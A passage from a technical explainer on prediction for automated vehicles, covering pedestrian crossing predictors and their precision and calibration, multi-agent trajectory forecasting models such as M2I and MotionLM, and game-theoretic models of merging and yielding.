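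As a remedy, Azarmi and colleagues replaced speed with the rate at which the distance between car and pedestrian changes. This reduced the loss caused by swaps from 12.8 points to 6.9. PCPA's accuracy with the new input was 0.84 at best. The models can still use the shortcut, because the distance to a pedestrian at the kerb shrinks at roughly the car's speed.

Vision-language models may use the same clue. In the 2025 tests, GPT-4V was 62% accurate on validation clips when instructed to observe the pedestrian's posture and orientation. Adding a sentence about how the car's speed had changed raised its accuracy to 72%. The model may have predicted how a pedestrian would respond to a slowing car, or used the slowing as a sign that the driver had noticed someone about to cross.

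### When two pedestrians in a hundred cross

Even a good predictor raises mostly false alarms when crossings are rare. Suppose 2% of 10,000 pedestrians cross in front of the vehicle, and the predictor catches 90% of these 200 but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It raises 180 correct alarms and 980 false ones, so about 16% of its alarms are correct.

In general, if *π* is the share of people who cross, *r* the recall and *f* the share of non-crossers wrongly flagged, the share of alarms that are right is

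precision = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

This predictor's accuracy is 90% whatever the share of crossers, because it classifies crossers and non-crossers equally well. Its precision is also 90% on a balanced test set, with equal numbers of each, but only 16% on the street. A program that never predicted a crossing would be 98% accurate on the street, but useless because it would miss every crossing.

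The same formula converts published scores. The table below takes the precision and recall that Azarmi and colleagues list for PCPA and those that Landry and Akhloufi report for TrajFusionNet+, works out *f* from PIE's 28% of crossers, and then changes only the share of people who cross:

| Predictor | Crossers missed | Others wrongly flagged | Alarms right in PIE | Alarms right if 2% cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
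| PCPA | 21% | 10% | 75% | 14% |
| TrajFusionNet+ | 12% | 6% | 86% | 24% |
| TrajFusionNet+ without speed | 24% | 4% | 87% | 26% |

The last column assumes that people on the street are as easy to classify as people in PIE. A real street has more pedestrians who are obviously not going to cross, which would reduce *f*. Some false alarms also involve people who are waiting to cross, because the label records only what they did.

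A vehicle runs its predictor many times on each pedestrian, so each person has many chances to trigger a false alarm. If the errors were independent, a 6% false-alarm rate would produce at least one false alarm in ten runs for almost half of the people who never cross. The true figure is probably lower because successive clips of one person are similar. But Rasouli and Kotseruba found that estimates of intention fluctuated across successive samples of the same pedestrian in all the models they tested, and that scores dropped considerably when they took this inconsistency into account.

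### Whether 20% means 20%

To weigh the harm of missing a crossing against the harm of braking needlessly, a planner needs calibrated probabilities. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the pedestrians it gives a 20% probability of crossing do cross. AUC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every output of a calibrated predictor would make its probabilities too low but leave its AUC unchanged. Precision, recall, F1 and accuracy don't measure calibration either, because with a threshold of 0.5 they treat outputs of 0.51 and 0.99 alike.

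The usual training method works against calibration. Crossers are a minority in PIE, so Kotseruba and colleagues gave each class a weight inversely proportional to its frequency, and Landry and Akhloufi also use a weighted loss. Without weights, cross-entropy is lowest when *p* equals the true frequency. With a weight *w* on crossers relative to non-crossers, it is lowest when

*p* / (1 − *p*) = *w* × true odds

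For PIE, *w* is 1,322 / 512, or 2.6, so the model would output about 22% for a pedestrian with a 10% chance of crossing. In effect, it learns to predict as if half of all pedestrians crossed.

If only 2% cross, the odds correction used earlier for JAAD converts an ideally trained model's output of 0.9 into a 16% probability of crossing, and an output of 0.5 into 2%. In the earlier example, a miss was a hundred times as harmful as a needless slowing, so the planner should slow at a 1% risk. Here, that means slowing at any output above about 0.33.

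A developer can make this correction only if the model's outputs match the frequencies in its training data, but neural networks are often overconfident. Developers can fix this by grouping predictions by predicted probability, counting the crossings in each group and adjusting the outputs to match. This requires a lot of data at the low probabilities that determine whether the car slows. A thousand pedestrians with a predicted risk of 1% should include only about ten who cross, and PIE's entire test set has fewer than a thousand people.

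### Slowing by degrees

False alarms are much less of a problem if the vehicle slows in proportion to the risk than if it makes an emergency stop each time, which would be intolerable when most alarms are false. Driving 30 metres at 20 mph instead of 25 adds about 0.7 seconds and shortens the distance needed to stop, at 4 m/s², from 16 metres to 10. In the example with 10,000 pedestrians, the 980 false alarms would add about 11 minutes of delay, not counting the time lost while changing speed, and the vehicle would already have slowed for 180 of the 200 people who crossed.

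*Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Encountering Pedestrians at Unsignalized Crossings* (2017) uses a rule of this kind to simulate a human driver. The rule calculates a desired speed from the pedestrian's position and velocity and updates it every second. The acceleration is the difference between the desired and current speeds divided by one second, up to a limit. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a desired speed of 8 m/s would brake at 2 m/s² and speed up again once the pedestrian had left the crossing.

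A predictor can also decline to answer yes or no. *Enhanced Motion Forecasting with Plug-and-Play Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) asks a multimodal model what each pedestrian will do in the next three seconds and tells it to answer "unsure" unless it is absolutely certain. A planner could respond to "unsure" by slowing a little and waiting for more evidence.

Graded slowing doesn't help with crossings that a predictor scores near zero, such as most of those in front of accelerating cars. It may also create a feedback loop with the speed shortcut. If a predictor treats falling speed as evidence of a crossing, a slight slowing raises the predicted probability, which leads the planner to slow the car further, even if the pedestrian has done nothing. She may then take the slowing as an invitation to cross, and the prediction will appear correct.

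## Forecasting the paths of road users, separately and jointly

A crossing predictor gives the probability that a pedestrian will step into the road. The planner also needs her position at each moment afterwards, and the positions of the cars and cyclists around her. Path forecasting predicts these positions for the next several seconds. The simplest method assumes that everyone keeps their present speed and direction.

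### Constant velocity

Constant-velocity extrapolation repeats a road user's last movement. If a pedestrian is at position *p* and moved by Δ in the last time step, her forecast position after *n* more steps is

*p* + *n*Δ

Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, compared the constant velocity rule with neural networks on recordings of 1,950 pedestrians in five places, such as university campuses and pedestrian zones. Each network received 3.2 seconds of movement and forecast the next 4.8 seconds. Constant velocity was off by an average of 0.39 metres over the path and 0.83 metres at its end. RED, the best of the published networks that gave a single path, was off by 0.44 and 0.91 metres, and a standard recurrent network by 0.99 and 2.08 metres.

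The networks did badly partly because they had learned which way people walk in particular places. At one of the five sites, outside a hotel, most people walked at right angles to the usual direction at the other four. When Schöller and colleagues gave RED relative movements instead of absolute positions and rotated the training paths at random, its average error at the hotel fell from 1.59 to 0.30 metres. Its average error over all five sites was then almost the same as the constant velocity model's.

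The networks also gained nothing from the extra information. RED did as well with one past movement as with seven, and slightly worse when it was given the true future positions of the 12 nearest people. Schöller and colleagues conclude that a pedestrian's history and neighbours matter less than researchers had believed. But the scores are averages over people who mostly walk straight ahead, so a method can score well and still fail whenever someone stops, starts or turns. The recordings also provide little evidence about how pedestrians and cars interact, which Schöller and colleagues think may be much more predictable.

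A constant-velocity model predicts that a pedestrian standing at the kerb will stay there indefinitely. The model is much more useful once she is walking, and it might have predicted Herzberg's path in Tempe if Uber's software had kept her tracking history. But it is sensitive to noise. If each of the last two measured positions, taken 0.4 seconds apart, is off by about 10 centimetres, the forecast is off by about 1.7 metres after 4.8 seconds.

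Constant velocity is also poor at predicting where people eventually go. In *Pedestrian Motion Model Using Non-Parametric Trajectory Clustering and Discrete Transition Points* (2020), it predicted the right final location 39% of the time. A model that had learned people's usual routes could make several predictions, and the right location was among them 95% of the time. Engineers still use constant velocity where a short forecast that takes little computation is enough. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026), which describes a planner for robots that move among people, uses it for pedestrians walking straight.

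### From map and motion to several paths

Learning can improve forecasts more on roads, where lanes and rules constrain movement. A constant-velocity forecast for a car entering a bend runs off the road. *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of a learned forecaster, in which an encoder summarises the scene and a decoder produces paths.

The encoder receives the map as shapes made of short line segments, labeled with traffic rules. It also receives each road user's type, size and recent positions, velocities and headings. Older systems drew all this as an overhead image, which lost precision and took more computation. In Zhou and colleagues' encoder, attention layers relate each road user's movements at different times to one another, then to the map, then to other road users, and repeat these steps once. The encoder outputs a list of numbers for each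 road user and map element. For a car, these numbers might represent that it is slowing in a right-turn lane behind a cyclist.

The decoder then produces a fixed number of paths, often six, each with a confidence score. For the car in the right-turn lane, one path might turn right with a score of 0.7 and another might continue straight with a score of 0.2.

Training is difficult because each recording contains only one of the possible futures. If the training process pulled all six paths toward that future, they would become copies of one another. Developers therefore usually correct only the path that came closest to what happened, a method called winner-take-all. This avoids averaging the futures, which would put a pedestrian two metres into the road when she will either cross or stay. But the other paths are corrected little, so several may be near-duplicates with similar scores. Zhou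 and colleagues' decoder instead puts the paths in order and makes each depend on the ones before it. Their training process rewards the earliest path that is close enough to the recording and lowers the scores of the rest, so later paths tend to cover other futures.

The six scores need not add up to 1. A planner needs calibrated probabilities to decide when to slow the car, and a ranking does not provide them, although Zhou and colleagues consider theirs sufficient for planning.

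### Displacement errors and misses

Let *y*ₜ be a road user's actual position at step *t* and *ŷ*ₜ the forecast position, with *T* steps in all. The average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE) are

ADE = (1/*T*) Σ |*ŷ*ₜ − *y*ₜ|

FDE = |*ŷ*_T − *y*_T|

For a forecast with *K* paths, minADE and minFDE are the lowest of the *K* errors. The miss rate is the share of cases in which none of the *K* paths comes within a set distance of the actual position.

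Suppose the woman at the kerb sets off at once at 1.4 metres per second, and a forecaster had given two paths:

| Forecast path | Confidence | Error after 1 s | Error after 2 s | Error after 3 s | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the kerb | 0.9 | 1.4 m | 2.8 m | 4.2 m | 2.8 m | 4.2 m |
| Crosses at 1.2 m/s | 0.1 | 0.2 m | 0.4 m | 0.6 m | 0.4 m | 0.6 m |

The minADE is 0.4 metres and the minFDE is 0.6 metres. The forecast does not count as a miss with a threshold of 1 metre after three seconds. The forecaster gave the correct path a low confidence, but the scores would be the same if that confidence had been 0.001.

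A method can also improve its best-of-*K* score just by spreading out its guesses. Schöller and colleagues turned their constant-velocity forecast by random angles, with a standard deviation of 25 degrees, and kept the best of 20 attempts. The average error fell from 0.39 to 0.28 metres, although the random turns added no information about pedestrians. Social GAN, a neural network scored in the same way, had a higher average error of 0.32 metres but did better at three of the five sites.

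Mean average precision (mAP) ranks forecasts by their confidence scores, so a confident miss lowers the result. Waymo's *Interaction Prediction*, which sets the rules for a public forecasting competition, groups the recorded futures into eight kinds, such as straight, left turn and stationary, and averages over them so that rare manoeuvres count as much as common ones. A variant called soft mAP does not penalise extra paths that also match the recording. Waymo's miss thresholds are half as wide for road users moving slower than 1.4 metres per second as for those moving faster than 11. A better score on any of these measures does not by itself show that driving is safer.

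### Two cars that cannot both go

Suppose two cars meet at opposite ends of a stretch of road that parked vehicles have narrowed to one lane. In the recordings, exactly one car goes first every time, and each goes first half the time. A marginal forecast, which covers one road user without saying which futures of the others go with it, correctly gives each car a 50% chance of going. Multiplying the two forecasts gives the wrong combinations:

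| Combination | Marginals multiplied | After removing collisions | In the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| A goes, B yields | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| B goes, A yields | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| Both yield | 25% | 33% | 0% |

Both marginal forecasts are already perfect, so a more accurate marginal forecaster would not help. An automated vehicle following car A might brake for a collision that never happens in such encounters. Removing the colliding combination leaves a forecast with a one-in-three chance that both cars wait, which never happens either. *M2I* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2022) points out another problem with removing collisions. A driver turning left may slow to keep a safe distance from another car, and a forecaster that ignores the other car may not produce that slower path.

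A joint forecast assigns probabilities to combinations of road users' future paths. For road users who do not affect each other, multiplying the probabilities from their separate forecasts gives the same result with less computation.

### Scoring pairs of paths

One way to build a joint forecast is to start with separate paths and score how well they fit together. Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023), in *MotionLM*, describe an earlier model of this kind, JFP. It first produces a small set of paths for each road user. A learned function then scores every pair of paths from different road users. For two cars, the calculation has the form

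P(*y*₁, *y*₂) ∝ *f*(*y*₁) × *f*(*y*₂) × *g*(*y*₁, *y*₂)

where *f* scores each path by itself and *g* scores the pair. On the narrow road, *f* is the same for going and yielding. If *g* is 1 when exactly one car goes and 0 otherwise, the formula gives the correct 50% to each of the two real outcomes.

Scoring can only choose among paths that the first stage produced. If car B's list contains no path in which the car slows early and then follows through the gap, scoring cannot add it. *JAM* (2025) avoids this limit by using marginal paths as proposals for a second stage that generates new joint paths.

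### Predicting an influencer, then a reactor

M2I forecasts one road user first and then the other's response. It works in four steps:

1. A classifier decides whether one of the two road users will pass ahead of the other. The one that passes is the influencer and the one that yields is the reactor.
2. A marginal forecaster produces *N* paths for the influencer.
3. For each of these, a conditional forecaster, which takes the influencer's future path as an input, produces *N* paths for the reactor.
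4. The system multiplies the probabilities of each of the *N*² pairs and keeps the six most likely.

In symbols, with *I* for the influencer's path, *R* for the reactor's and *X* for the observed scene,

P(*I*, *R* | *X*) ≈ P(*I* | *X*) × P(*R* | *X*, *I*)

On the narrow road, if car A is the influencer, it has a 50% chance of going and a 50% chance of yielding. B yields whenever A goes and goes whenever A yields, so multiplying A's probabilities by B's conditional probabilities again gives the correct joint forecast. The result is the same if B is treated as the influencer, because the multiplication rule holds in either order. The classifier's labels still matter in practice, because a conditional forecaster trained on reactors may predict influencers badly.

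Sun and colleagues created the training labels automatically. They found the point where two recorded paths came closest and labelled whoever reached it later as yielding. The classifier agreed with these labels in 90% of cases. But the labels only show the order of arrival, and a driver can arrive second without yielding.

The method also depends on a good forecast of the influencer. When M2I was given the influencer's recorded path, its best forecast for a reacting vehicle was off by 2.43 metres after eight seconds, compared with 3.45 metres for a marginal forecast. When it was given only the best predicted path, the advantage disappeared, with an error of 3.49 metres. Considering several influencer paths recovers some of the advantage. *FJMP* (2022), which extends the idea to chains of many road users, includes examples in which a wrong forecast for the influencer leads to a wrong forecast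 for the reactor.

*SSL-Interactions* (2024) criticises the need to classify road users as influencers or reactors while the vehicle is driving, because this may introduce errors and scale poorly to larger groups. M2I also assumes that influence runs one way, but on the narrow road both drivers may edge forward and watch each other before either commits. *A Unified Framework for Trajectory Prediction with Explicit Planning and Reaction Decomposition* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) drops the fixed roles and assumes that each road user first plans around what others are expected to do, then makes small adjustments. Unlike game-theoretic models, none of these models represents motives explicitly.

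### Moving everyone forward in half-second steps

MotionLM, which Seff and colleagues developed at Waymo, generates the movements of all the road users together. It uses the same method as language models, which produce text one token, or piece of a word, at a time, but each of its tokens is a movement over half a second. The 169 possible tokens combine 13 options along each of two axes, and one of the 13 repeats the previous movement along that axis. A road user that always received this option on both axes would follow the constant-velocity forecast.

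At each step, the model calculates a probability for all 169 movements of each road user, given the scene and everything that all of them have done so far. It draws one movement for each road user at the same time, adds these to the record and moves on to the next half-second. If *A*ₜ stands for all the movements at step *t*, the probability of a whole joint future is

P(*A*₁, …, *A*₁₆ | *X*) = Π P(*A*ₜ | *A*₁, …, *A*ₜ₋₁, *X*)

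Each rollout is one possible eight-second future, predicted in sixteen steps. The model produces up to 512 rollouts, groups similar ones and outputs six joint forecasts, whose probabilities it estimates from the rollouts.

The draws within a single step are independent, so both cars on the narrow road may start forward in the first half-second. In the next step, each car's probabilities depend on what both have done, so if A has moved further, B becomes more likely to brake. Seff and colleagues justify the half-second step by noting that drivers generally need at least that long to release the accelerator when a vehicle ahead brakes.

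### How much joint forecasting helps

Seff and colleagues varied how often the modelled road users could respond to one another. When they could respond only at the start, which amounts to marginal forecasting, a single copy of the model had a joint mAP of 0.156 and missed 51.1% of cases. When they could respond every half-second, mAP rose to 0.169 and misses fell to 49.4%. The effect on consistency was larger. The two road users' forecasts overlapped, meaning they would have collided, in about 4.0% of scenes without the half-second updates and 2.9% with them.

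Sun and colleagues compared three methods that used the same underlying forecaster, TNT, for pairs of vehicles eight seconds ahead:

| Method | Forecasts that overlap | mAP | minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal forecasts combined | 42% | 0.10 | 8.7 m |
| Direct joint forecast | 34% | 0.13 | 14.1 m |
| Influencer, then reactor | 20% | 0.14 | 8.5 m |

The overlap rates cannot be compared with MotionLM's because the models and test conditions differ. In both studies, though, modelling the interaction improved consistency more than accuracy. A joint method can also be less accurate than a marginal one. In Sun and colleagues' main experiment, the direct joint method could consider only 80 destinations for each road user, which probably explains much of its error.

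### The Waymo interactive benchmark

The usual test for joint forecasting is the interactive task of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of about 103,000 recorded scenes of 20 seconds each. A model receives one second of movement and a map, and may submit up to six joint forecasts of how two labelled road users will move over the next eight seconds. A forecast counts as correct only if it places both road users within the thresholds, so a model gets no credit for predicting one correctly in one forecast and the other correctly in a different forecast.

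Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel ModeSeq*, list the results of the 2025 competition, which their model won. The table adds the earlier scores that Seff and colleagues give for M2I and MotionLM:

| Model | Year | mAP | Miss rate | minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2I | 2022 | 0.12 | 55% | 2.8 m |
| MotionLM | 2023 | 0.22 | 41% | 2.0 m |
| RetroMotion | 2025 | 0.25 | 43% | 2.1 m |
| BeTop | 2025 | 0.25 | 44% | 2.3 m |
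| IMPACT | 2025 | 0.27 | 43% | 2.3 m |
| Parallel ModeSeq | 2025 | 0.29 | 38% | 1.7 m |

All the values are averages over forecasts of 3, 5 and 8 seconds. Waymo updated its metrics in 2024, so comparisons across the years are approximate. It also changed its ranking metric, from mAP in the 2021 version of *Interaction Prediction* to soft mAP in 2025, when Parallel ModeSeq scored 0.298 and IMPACT 0.272. IMPACT predicts road users' intentions alongside their paths (Sun, Yue and colleagues, 2025, *IMPACT*).

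Even the winner had no correct forecast among its six in 38% of cases. The task is hard partly because Waymo chose pairs that behave in interesting ways, and partly because both forecasts have to be right. When Seff and colleagues scored road users individually on the interactive validation scenes, MotionLM missed 14% of them. If these misses were independent, it would miss at least one road user in about 26% of pairs, but its joint miss rate on those scenes was 41%. Much of the difference probably arises because six paths for each road user allow 36 combinations per pair, while the joint task allows only six.

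According to Waymo's *Challenges*, the company is not holding formal competitions in 2026, although researchers can still submit models to its leaderboards. The 2025 results are therefore the latest from a formal contest.

### Forecasts that depend on the vehicle's plan

When one of the two road users is the ego vehicle, its planner needs a forecast of how others would move under each candidate plan. A conditional forecast takes a possible future path of the ego vehicle as an input and predicts the paths of other road users. In an example from Seff and colleagues, MotionLM's most likely forecast for a pedestrian alone was that she would cross. When the forecast was conditioned on a nearby vehicle turning, the model predicted that she would wait.

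Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, trained one model to make both kinds of forecast. The model makes a conditional forecast for road user B when given road user A's future path, and a marginal forecast when that input is switched off. The difference between the two measures how much knowing A's path changes the forecast for B. If it is small, the planner can treat B as independent of A. *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2026) describes a model that needs only a rough path for the ego vehicle, such as the left turn implied by a vehicle's indicator.

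A planner can be too cautious if its forecasts are not conditional on the ego vehicle's actions. If it gives another car a 50% chance of entering a narrow stretch of road whatever the ego vehicle does, it may keep waiting even when the other driver is waiting for the ego vehicle to go first.

### Observing that a car slowed and making it slow

Conditional forecasts learned from recordings can mislead a planner in the opposite direction. Suppose an automated vehicle is waiting behind another car in a queue. In recordings of similar queues, the front car moves off within three seconds 40% of the time, and the driver behind never moves before it does. Then

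P(front moves | rear moves) = 100%

P(front moves | do(rear moves)) = 40%

The first line describes what an observer can infer from seeing the rear car move. The second uses "do", a notation from causal statistics, for making the rear car move regardless of what is ahead. A planner needs the second probability. If it used the first, it would treat driving forward as safe because the front car will move too, and it would hit the front car whenever that car stayed still.

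Tolstaya and colleagues' training method allows this mistake because the model receives A's whole recorded path, including movements that come after the ones it is predicting for B. MotionLM can avoid it by fixing the ego vehicle's movements and generating everyone else's step by step, so that each response depends only on what has already happened. Seff and colleagues compared the two approaches on a scene in which the rear of two cars brakes to a stop. The version that received the rear car's whole future path predicted that the front car would stop too, while the step-by-step version predicted that the front car would drive on.

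The less realistic version still scored better, with a soft mAP of 0.427, compared with 0.410 for step-by-step conditioning and 0.395 for marginal forecasts. A road user's recorded future contains clues about what everyone else did, so a model that uses those clues matches the recording more closely. A developer who chose by score alone would choose the wrong version for planning.

Even when a step-by-step model puts events in the right order, it can still learn the same shortcut as crossing predictors and treat a driver's slowing as the cause of a crossing that the driver anticipated. Seff and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot establish causes from recordings in which some influences are unobserved.

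The same mistake can occur on the narrow road. In the recordings, B yields every time A goes, so when the ego vehicle is in A's place, a conditional forecast gives a 100% chance that B will yield if the ego vehicle goes. But A's driver may have gone only when B was already holding back. A planner that relied on this forecast would go every time, including in the half of encounters in which B does not hold back. Recordings in which a vehicle slowed or went for reasons unrelated to the other road user would help show whether its action caused the other's response, but ordinary driving provides few of them.

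### Computing cost and the number of road users

If each road user has six possible paths, two road users have 36 combinations of paths, five have 7,776 and ten have about 60 million. Methods that begin with many candidate paths per road user reach large numbers of combinations with fewer road users. Zhou and colleagues note in their 2025 report that 64 candidates for each of two road users make 4,096 pairs.

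None of the three approaches has to list every combination of paths. Ten road users form 45 pairs, so scoring 36 combinations of paths for each pair takes 1,620 scores, although finding the best overall combination from them takes further work. M2I can chain its forecasts from one road user to the next if the influences do not form a loop. In MotionLM, the record of movements grows in proportion to the number of road users, from 32 tokens for two to 160 for ten, but attention compares tokens with one another, so its computation grows roughly with the square of the number of tokens.

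Sampling more rollouts takes longer. On the graphics processors that Seff and colleagues used, MotionLM took 20 milliseconds to produce 16 rollouts for two road users and 138 milliseconds to produce 256. A planner that used 64 rollouts for each of 20 possible plans would need almost 0.9 seconds if it processed the plans one after another. Processing them in parallel would be faster but require more hardware.

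Rare events are easier to miss with fewer rollouts. An outcome with a 1% probability has only a 28% chance of appearing at least once in 32 rollouts, compared with 99% in 512. MotionLM also discards the least likely movements at each step, up to 5% of the total probability, because this makes the samples more realistic. The discarded movements could include a pedestrian's sudden step into the road.

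Parallel ModeSeq limits its output to six complete scenes, however many road users they contain. Six may be too few on a busy street, because three unrelated pairs of road users, each pair with two possible outcomes, already have eight combinations. An ADS can reduce the problem by jointly forecasting only the road users likely to affect one another and treating the rest separately, but it has to make that selection before it can observe what any of them will do.

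## Game-theoretic models of merging, turning and yielding

Game theory analyses decisions in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. In traffic, it can forecast how a driver or pedestrian will respond to the ego vehicle. The modeller assigns goals to each road user and works out which action best serves those goals. The model calculates the response from these assumed goals instead of learning it from recordings, so the forecast's accuracy depends on whether the assumptions are right.

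### When every path looks blocked

Many planners treat the forecasts of other road users as fixed and look for a path that avoids them all. In dense traffic there may be no such path. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem in crowds. Beyond a certain level of complexity, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive movements.

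Trautman and Krause argue that freezing has little to do with individual forecasts or their uncertainty, even though uncertainty adds up in a crowd. If each of eight pedestrians independently has a 10% chance of blocking a path, the path stays clear only 43% of the time. But according to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), even a robot that knew everyone else's exact path could freeze if its planner had no model of cooperation.

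Suppose cars 4.5 metres long are travelling at 10 metres per second, with 20 metres from one front bumper to the next, which leaves gaps of 15.5 metres. An automated vehicle of the same length is trying to merge, and its planner requires 7 metres of clear road both ahead and behind, so it needs a gap of 18.5 metres. If the planner assumes that every driver will hold their speed, the vehicle waits on the ramp until the traffic thins. But if one driver slows to 9 metres per second for three seconds, the gap in front of her grows by 3 metres and the vehicle fits. The planner can find this merge only if it accounts for the possibility that she will make room.

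### Planning around a driver's response

In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) let the planner account for how human drivers respond to the car. They assume the human driver maximises a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes. Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes this function as a weighted sum of features such as the distances to lane boundaries and other cars. The team learned the weights from people driving in a simulator, using inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the rewards that would make the recorded driving most likely.

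Let *a* be a plan for the automated vehicle, *h* a plan for the human driver and *x* the current situation. The human's best response to *a* is

*b*(*a*) = the *h* that maximises *R*_human(*x*, *a*, *h*)

and the planner chooses

the *a* that maximises *R*_vehicle(*x*, *a*, *b*(*a*))

Game theorists call this a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, game. The vehicle leads, and the human takes its plan as given. On the ramp, the planner might compare waiting with edging toward the lane. If it calculates that the driver behind would slow to 9 metres per second in response, it chooses to edge toward the lane.

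This calculation produced several recognisable manoeuvres that nobody had programmed as signals. The vehicle merged in front of a driver to make her slow down, blocked two lanes so that she would move to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that she would go first.

The main weakness of these models is that they assume the human driver responds optimally. For that to hold, she must have noticed the automated vehicle, anticipate its plan and want what the reward function specifies. If she is looking at her phone, the gap on the ramp stays at 15.5 metres. If the vehicle merges anyway and keeps 7 metres in front of it, it leaves 4 metres behind it, which she covers in 0.4 seconds.

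Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, relaxed this assumption. They model the human driver as only "noisily" optimal, and the vehicle estimates her driving style and attention as it drives. It can also act to learn about her, for example by inching forward at an intersection to see whether she lets it through. They found that this worked considerably better than passive observation, and that their planner was more efficient than one that treated the person as a moving obstacle. But by inching forward the vehicle also asks her to yield, so it can change the behaviour it is trying to measure.

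### What it takes for an oncoming driver to yield

A reward function that covers only a driver's own time, comfort and safety cannot easily explain why people brake to let strangers turn. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, added social value orientation (SVO), a measure from psychology of how much weight a person gives to another's outcome relative to their own. They express it as an angle φ:

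utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × the other's reward

At 0° a driver is egoistic and considers only her own reward. At 45° she is prosocial and weights her own reward and the other person's equally, and at 90° she is altruistic and considers only the other's. At −45° she is competitive and counts the other's gain as her loss.

Suppose an automated vehicle is waiting to make an unprotected turn, which means crossing oncoming traffic that no signal stops. An oncoming driver would lose 2 seconds by slowing to let it through and would save it 6 seconds. Compared with driving on, yielding is worth

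−2 cos φ + 6 sin φ

to her. This is positive when tan φ is greater than 2/6, or 1/3, so she yields if φ is above about 18°.

The threshold depends on the situation as well as the driver. If she is closer and would lose 5 seconds, tan φ must exceed 5/6 and the threshold rises to about 40°. If a large gap follows right behind her, so that yielding would save the vehicle only 1 second, a driver who loses 2 needs an angle above 63°. A driver with the same φ may therefore yield at one junction and drive on at the next. The planner has to estimate both φ and the time she would lose by yielding, and an error in either can put the vehicle in front of a car that isn't going to slow. Cruise's 2022 left-turn crash, for example, followed a wrong forecast of an oncoming car's path.

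### Estimating φ from movement

Schwarting's team inferred the angle φ for each driver from her movement. For each candidate angle, their system predicts the path that would maximise her utility. The further this path is from the one she takes, the lower the likelihood of that angle.

In the turning example, suppose the system predicts that an egoistic driver will hold her speed and a prosocial one will brake at 1.5 m/s². She actually brakes at 1.2 m/s². After one second she is 0.6 metres behind the egoistic prediction and 0.15 metres ahead of the prosocial one. With a Gaussian likelihood and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the odds are only about 2 to 1 in favour of the prosocial angle. After two seconds the distances are 2.4 and 0.6 metres, and the odds are almost 50,000 to 1. The estimate becomes more certain quickly, but only once she starts to respond. In Schwarting and colleagues'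 simulated merge, the estimate was also inaccurate until the two cars began to interact, and it drifted away from the true value afterwards.

Schwarting's team planned by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans from which no driver can gain by changing only their own. They used this instead of a leader-follower game because in much traffic it is unclear who leads. One way to find an equilibrium is iterative best response, which adjusts each driver's plan in turn to suit the others' until the plans stop changing. This can take many rounds, so the team rewrote the problem as a single optimisation that finds a local solution.

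They tested the forecasts on 92 merges from NGSIM, a set of recordings of US Highway 101, in which cars joined congested traffic from a ramp. In the baseline, each driver planned her own best path and treated the others as obstacles that would keep to their lanes. The published errors are mean squared errors relative to that baseline. Their square roots, in the last column, are closer to what an error in metres would show:

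| Forecast | Relative mean squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no interaction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Game, every driver egoistic | 0.947 | 0.97 |
| Game, best constant φ for each merge | 0.821 | 0.91 |
| Game, φ re-estimated continuously | 0.753 | 0.87 |

The main result is a 25% reduction in squared error, or about 13% in distance. Most of the reduction came from φ, since the game with egoistic drivers reduced the error by only 5%. However, the baseline was weak, and the comparison did not include a learned forecaster, so it cannot show whether a game predicts merges better than a network trained on the same recordings. The unprotected turn was tested only in simulation, and the researchers decided in advance that two oncoming drivers would be egoistic and a third altruistic.

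φ also probably does not measure character here. In one recorded merge, the estimate for the driver behind was egoistic at two seconds, more prosocial at five, when the driver dropped back, and egoistic again after the other car had merged. Personality does not change twice in a few seconds, so the estimate seems to summarise how accommodating the driver is being at that moment. That is still useful to a planner, but it gives less warning than a stable trait would.

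### Limited reasoning and noisy choice

At a Nash equilibrium, each driver has in effect fully worked out everyone else's reasoning. But drivers have only a second or two to decide, and *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) notes that some plan ahead while others react instinctively. Level-*k* models limit the depth of reasoning. A level-0 driver ignores the others and, for example, keeps going. A level-1 driver responds as if everyone else were at level 0, and a level-2 driver responds as if everyone else were at level 1.

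On the narrow road between parked vehicles, a level-1 driver yields because she expects the other driver to keep going, and a level-2 driver goes because she expects the other to yield. A level-1 driver and a level-2 driver therefore pass each other smoothly. Two level-1 drivers both stop, while two level-2 drivers both start forward and have to brake. An equilibrium in which one driver goes and the other yields doesn't include these false starts, which are common on real streets. To use the level-based model, an automated vehicle has to estimate the other driver's level from her first movements and then reason one level higher.

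Another alternative keeps the utilities but makes the choice noisy. The probability of an action rises with its utility without ever reaching 100%:

P(action) ∝ e^(*β* × utility)

With a large *β* the driver almost always takes the better option, and with *β* at zero she chooses at random. For the oncoming driver who would lose 2 seconds to save the vehicle 6, an illustrative *β* of 1 per second gives:

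| φ | Value of yielding (s) | Strictly rational driver | Probability of yielding with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| −45° (competitive) | −5.7 | Drives on | 0.3% |
| 0° (egoistic) | −2.0 | Drives on | 12% |
| 18.4° | 0 | Indifferent | 50% |
| 45° (prosocial) | +2.8 | Yields | 94% |

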